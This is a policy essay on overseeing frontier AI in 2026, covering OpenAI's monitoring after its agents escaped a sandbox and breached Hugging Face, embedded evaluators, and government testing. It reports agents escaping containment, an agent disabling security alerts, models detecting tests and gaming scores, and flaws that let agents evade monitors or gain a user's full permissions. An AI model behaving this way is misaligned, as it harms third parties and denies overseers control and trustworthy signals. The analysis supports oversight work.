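OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have prevented the July attack. When it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, as Diario TI points out in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI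 had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

The September case is better evidence because the monitor caught a real escape that it had not encountered before, but it doesn't show how many escapes the monitor misses. To find some of them, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first, cheapest filter considers harmless to a more thorough reviewer. If the filter misses a rare kind of misconduct altogether, each case has only a 5% chance of reaching that reviewer.

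### Reviews before research, staff use and release

OpenAI's older rules focused mainly on release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required enough protection before deployment for a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field. It required protection during development only once a model reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI could therefore train and test a model below that level for months before these requirements applied, and they might never apply if it didn't deploy the model.

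The company began to change this in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that building and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Its reasons included the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

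On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce written safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The paper describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

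Under these guidelines, several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. The reviewers might include the head of research, the head of security and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, which would help with faked records. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what should happen before staff or customers use a model.

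OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also covers those later steps. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Sandboxes with no live internet access, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's employees, for practical work | The model's own training to behave well, controls around it, and live monitoring |
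| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The model's training and the controls around it |

During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot yet trust the model and relies mostly on containment. It has groups of its strongest models try to escape so staff can find the gaps first. Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages. Sandboxes then provide much less protection, so the review before internal deployment has to establish whether the model's behaviour is good enough.

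OpenAI can now also stop a model much faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room cuts off further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, Control Room would have shortened the two and a half hours only slightly if most of that time was spent deciding whether to give the order.

OpenAI still makes all these decisions itself. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. A reviewer with a veto can stop a research team that wants to continue, but all the senior managers in OpenAI's plan work for the company whose progress they would delay.

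### Is internal use the right moment to test?

METR's argument that a model can be dangerous before public release looks much stronger after July 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the break-in was like a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. A rule requiring testing only before release would not have protected it, because OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved.

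A test before internal deployment might not have helped either, because the agents did the damage during a test. A capability evaluation with few safeguards may be one of the most dangerous uses of a model. So the July case is mainly an argument for checks before training and testing begin, covering the sandbox, the monitoring and the ability to stop a run. OpenAI now does its first review at about that point.

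Real work can also reveal problems that an earlier check missed, as Anthropic found after its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an internal case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched off the alerts. A test designer would probably not have thought of this case beforehand.

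Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is taking a test. Contrary to what most people would expect, OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. A test before internal use could therefore make a model look worse than it is. But models that did better in the tests generally did better in real use too, so the tests are still useful for comparing models.

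Earlier checks take considerable time and computing power. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, although they covered different work. The company moved staff to security and alignment, and many projects had to wait for safer environments. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The delays also affected safety research, which uses the same models and computers, so OpenAI moved it to the secured environments first. When OpenAI withdrew the model that had posted its benchmark results, one employee welcomed the decision but said it had slowed the company's own work.

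Developers bear most of these costs, while organisations such as Hugging Face bear much of the harm if the checks fail. Developers are therefore likely to check too little, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Applying the strictest rules only to the most capable AI models can lower the cost per model. OpenAI already does this to some extent. Its August rules required monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards, and of every use of tools by Astra.

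The evidence supports a review before a powerful model gets tools in training, and another before staff connect it to real systems. Long outside tests at both points would be harder to justify for every model, because developers train many versions and discard most of them. They would make more sense for the largest training runs, where a mistake could do the most damage. After California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, the company announced agreements with four independent evaluators, including METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

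## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators are part of a change that began in 2026. Before then, independent evaluators tested the most capable models almost entirely from outside the companies that made them. Anthropic and OpenAI have now let small teams into their offices to examine systems that only employees used to see. This is usually called an embedded assessment, and people mostly disagree about how close the evaluators' access should come to an employee's.

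### Tests from outside the company

Evaluators usually get access to a checkpoint of the model shortly before launch, give it tasks and study the answers. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. OpenAI gave testers of o3, an earlier model, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). This was an improvement on the testing of GPT-4, in which ARC never had access to the released version.

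The developer decides whether these tests happen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes what three companies' safety frameworks promise about outside testing. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by "external parties as appropriate", OpenAI's provides for work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". A company could release a model without any outside test and still keep to this wording.

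The time allowed for testing seems to have shrunk. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that used to take months, and that some testers of o3 would get less than a week. OpenAI told the newspaper it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and automated tests are little help in finding capabilities that nobody yet knows to test for. Anthropic's outside testers had similarly little time with two of its models.

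Testers given more time with the finished model would still miss most of its history. Charnock and colleagues report that while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may also stop writing down a suspicious line of reasoning but continue to act on it. A tester who sees only the last checkpoint may then find no sign of a problem that was visible earlier in training. The tester also can't examine the monitoring, sandboxes and permissions around the model, which failed before the attack on Hugging Face.

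### The first evaluators on site

METR ran the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system covered only activity that another piece of software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read, would relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with access only to the model could have run thousands of tasks without finding the flaw, because it was not in the model.

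OpenAI held a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

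One or two people found serious flaws at each company in three weeks, which suggests that the systems had many more. Outsiders can't easily judge how bad the flaws were. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its pilot, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own that it had done so.

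A shortage of people also limits what evaluators can check. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They also could not query the model involved, so they could not use it to test their explanations of its behaviour.

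### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Amodei considers such evaluators key to checking that developers follow their stated safety practices. The arrangement would be ongoing, unlike the three-week pilot in March. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

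The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

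ITPro reports that when OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, it said they supported its commitments under the Accord, which it described as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The difference matters because a company could arrange such an assessment without giving anyone an employee's access.

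### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the four evaluators' assessments as pilots. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against the people who build or use them. METR is assessing a training run, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is assessing OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

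| Evaluator | What it examines | Extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with OpenAI able to ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider test of monitoring is under discussion | Samples of checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
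| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Help with monitoring and correcting training runs | Internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

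Apollo's assessment is the largest whose size is public. Its six people will put in about 100 weeks of work in total if they work full time, compared with three weeks in METR's pilot at Anthropic. They will examine whether training rewarded a model for subverting its safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has tried to during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes among these any attempts to subvert the controls on the model's successors, as well as those on the model itself. This is a real concern because developers now use their models to train and check the next ones.

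METR is assessing only one training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more. This is useful because the aim is to find problems OpenAI did not think of. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

Transluce's assessment could affect how much people trust all of OpenAI's other results, because a good score on a deception test means little if the test misses most deception. Anthropic had such a case with "Hacker-Opus", a model that pursued high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. Automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, although it was very willing to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. A second team is more likely to find such a gap if it can see the tests and the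 models' unedited reasoning rather than only the final scores.

The publication rules are better than those for the July pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and what difference that made. It also has editorial control over its report.

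Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

The second restriction is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also internal-only, so if Transluce found the same problem in a similar model, it couldn't tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

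Complaints about access or redactions also go to that committee if Transluce's contact person and then OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee has had the power to delay a release since 2024. None of the four evaluators has that power, so an evaluator who finds something alarming in an unreleased model has to persuade the committee to act. The evaluator may not be able to warn anyone outside the company.

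### How close to an employee's access?

Transluce says its access is neither "employee-level" nor "employee-like". Critics of the agreements say the same about all four evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo works with a list of approved employees. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

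This rule is likely to deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager has little reason to make it if the company will know about the conversation beforehand. Internal messages matter for a similar reason. Before the Hugging Face attack, they might have shown an outsider that two teams had each seen part of the problem, which a formal document probably would not have shown.

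As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei had given such checks as the main purpose of embedded evaluators. An outsider could check whether OpenAI follows its new rules on pausing training and reviewing alerts, for example by sampling serious alerts and measuring how long staff took to respond.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true for the questions they have agreed to study, but the critics mainly object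 that OpenAI had to agree to those questions.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers made the dispute worse. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during outside work on safety. The three now say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after the promise.

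Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this problem, because employees would know which conversations could get them fired.

Developers have reasons to restrict access. An evaluator in the office may overhear research plans valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries deal with this. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound by a similar rule might pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a rival.

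Inviting evaluators in also carries a legal risk, because their reports may become evidence in a future lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about the breach. Developers that keep evaluators out avoid this risk, so a voluntary system puts the most open developers at a disadvantage. This is one of the stronger arguments for making embedded assessments compulsory.

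### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Bond ratings show what can go wrong when a company chooses its own evaluator. A company that issues bonds pays an agency such as Moody's to rate their safety, and can go to another agency if it expects a better rating there. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating, triple-A, to many securities based on risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the American government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

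Fees are a smaller problem in OpenAI's agreements. Transluce and its staff take no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation either. But both depend on OpenAI for access to its next model, much as a rating agency depends on its clients for income. Borrowers' defaults help show whether ratings were accurate, but if an evaluator wrongly clears a model, the mistake may stay hidden until someone notices the model misbehaving.

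Goodfire is a different case because a developer could buy it. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The prospect of such a sale could influence a company much more than a fee for one assessment. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a research partner than to an auditor.

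Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

One option is a common fund that pays evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a test of a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and rechecked some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the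 factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that pooled money would work without random assignment and rechecking. For AI, assignment is probably the most important of the three. If a common fund paid METR but OpenAI could still refuse to let METR in, OpenAI would keep most of its influence. Rechecking would also be harder than in Gujarat, because a second evaluator would need access to the same checkpoints and records, and there is no agreed limit for deception as there is for smoke.

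Editorial control stops a developer from rewriting a report, but the evaluator can still publish only what the developer lets it see and does not redact. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and having the evaluator state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. They also mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. That would defeat the purpose of editorial control, because developers would be most likely to withdraw from assessments that went badly.

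A public registry would at least make withdrawals visible. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the published studies with a full list of 74 trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. Of the published trials, 94% appeared successful, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all 74 successful. The researchers could find this gap only because the regulator had a list of all the trials.

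An AI registry could record each assessment's scope, start date and expected report when the developer and evaluator sign the agreement. OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce have already published much of this for the current pilots, so people will notice if a report doesn't appear. But a registry wouldn't show whether a developer chose a narrow scope to keep evaluators away from a known problem.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator. A minimum standard would be more practical than identical terms, because someone checking training data does not need the same systems as someone attacking a monitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain any refusal. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations,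 and Transluce will use them to describe its pilot's conditions. If all serious evaluators insisted on the same minimum, a developer would find it harder to replace a demanding evaluator with a more accommodating one.

### When evaluators should be there

So far, embedded assessments have taken place when the developer agreed to them, and most have lasted for a period fixed in advance. A fixed period is easy to plan, which is a considerable advantage for a first pilot. But evaluators may make their most important discovery in the last week and have no time to follow it up. A flexible period would let them stay until they had an answer, although the developer would have to provide staff and secure rooms for longer than it expected.

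Periodic visits would let evaluators check whether the developer had fixed earlier problems, but evaluators could miss what happens between visits. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If evaluators had made one short visit every three months, the chance of a visit during those 46 days would have been about 50%. They would also have had to look at the right system. If the developer knows the dates, it can tidy up beforehand, so Charnock and colleagues include unannounced visits among the options.

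A serious incident or the start of a large training run can also trigger a visit. But an incident can trigger a visit only if somebody notices it, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the intrusion into the Medicare portal. The start of a training run is a better trigger because the developer always knows about it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where this is not yet possible, they would temporarily accept periodic visits of flexible length. Brundage and colleagues would time each assessment according to how fast its subject changes. They suggest occasional deep reviews of a company's governance and safety culture, reviews after releases and incidents, and constant automated checks on the systems that change from day to day.

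The second plan needs fewer people, which matters because few organisations can do this work. But automated checks would have to be independent of the developer's monitoring, or an agent that got past one might get past both. METR's discovery at Anthropic also came from a person deliberately trying to break the system. With so few evaluators, it is probably best to have them present throughout the largest training runs and to leave routine checks to software they have tested.

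Continuous evaluation during training would also cause less delay than a longer test before launch. Evaluators can study checkpoints while training continues, and developers can give them access to those checkpoints in much the same way as to finished models. Charnock and colleagues note that early pilots could start with tests that evaluators write and developers run on their own checkpoints. Developers would reveal less this way, but evaluators would have to trust the developers to run the tests properly and report every result.

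## Government testers: the American order of June 2026 and the British institute

Government testers usually get a model after the developer's staff have used it and before customers can. They can use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that independent evaluators lack, and they don't need the developer's money. But in the United States and Britain, they can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

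### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable models.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Wider release comes later.

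The government's review comes before a model's release to the partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not set how much earlier than the public the partners get access. It also sets no minimum length for the government's own access, so a developer could give the government a model for two days and still comply.

The order would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can ask the government about models they are still developing, but the 30-day period counts back from a planned release to partners. OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved, so the 30-day period would never have started. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to make a biological weapon.

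The same section rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer breaks no rule by refusing to take part, or by releasing a model after the government has found something alarming in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

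### How 90 days became 30

An earlier version gave the government 90 days. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. AI companies had argued that compulsory testing would slow them down while their Chinese competitors faced no similar rule.

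Accounts differ on whether the 90 days would have been compulsory. The Next Web says they would have been. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the length of access was the only substantive difference between the two versions, which would make both voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made access compulsory. The most likely explanation is that officials had already dropped the requirement by 21 May, and that some reports mixed up the two drafts.

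Thirty days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice. Some outside evaluators have had only a week. But one tester of GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months, which would have fit within 90 days but not 30. A short window makes it more important for government testers to have their tests ready before the model arrives.

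### The framework nobody can read

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later and said a meeting with industry would follow, but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that there was no indication of when the White House might release it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". His comments don't show what the government found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

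The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the review covers only closed models, not those with open weights. The government would examine models in secure environments, and the developer's employees could make only limited use of them during the 30 days. If that is right, the review would also restrict internal deployment, which the June order does not mention. This is weak evidence, because it is a second-hand account of a report based on three unnamed sources.

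The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published tasks, and the tasks might teach people how to attack real systems. The reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed the framework mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. Smaller companies may therefore not know what their larger competitors have agreed to.

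Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. There are no public criteria for trusted partners either. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations and that the government publish the criteria for partners. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the Defense Department, so they could check the benchmark without revealing it. But the extra step would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

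### The American testing centre

The order does not name the government's existing testers, although Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to play a meaningful part. They work at a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

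OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The agreements were not legally binding and gave the institute access to major models before and after release, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of government may join the testing, which can take place in classified settings. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

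By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough each evaluation was, since a quick comparison is worth much less than a month-long investigation. The American authorities also did not say which models they had tested or what changes they had negotiated in the new agreements, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul.

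The centre also helps to design tests. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with the centre. DualChem contains 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models tend to score too high on widely distributed tests because they have learned from them, so a government needs questions that no model has seen.

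The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April, a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still its acting director.

The public also learns less from the centre than before. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

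In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and funding. Critics fear officials could soften or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes.

Political pressure could also work against a developer. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies it is in conflict with. Published criteria and results would make either kind of interference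 easier to spot.

### The British institute's tests

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as part of the government's science and technology department. Its budget is about $80 million a year, if the Associated Press comparison is right. It too relies on voluntary agreements and has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The main difference for the public is that the institute still publishes many of its results.

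The British institute tested Mythos Preview with two kinds of task. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must find a hidden piece of data by exploiting a weakness in software. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

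Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of the British institute's cyber ranges, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's post. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges.

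Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Whether the model can succeed at all may therefore matter more than its exact success rate.

The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It did not claim that the model could break into well-defended ones. At the time, the institute's test ranges had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

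The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, management and research, and protections that the earlier ranges lacked. The model had to take control of the research network without being told how, and the designers had not planted a route for it to find.

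The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time the institute used the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 and took about 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

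The institute was more struck by how the models did it. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because larger budgets or human guidance might produce better ones.

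Several features made the test network easier to attack than a well-run company's. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were watching for intruders, and one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models skip part of the intended attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). All 23 successes were against the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would succeed against others.

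Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, took a similar view. Its deputy technology chief said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he called them a significant step up and told British organisations to reconsider their risks. Because the results were published, a company that runs its own network can act on such a warning even if it never uses the model.

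The institute published the results and its warning on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has said that it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so the developer may learn of a problem well before the public does.

### Findings that changed a release

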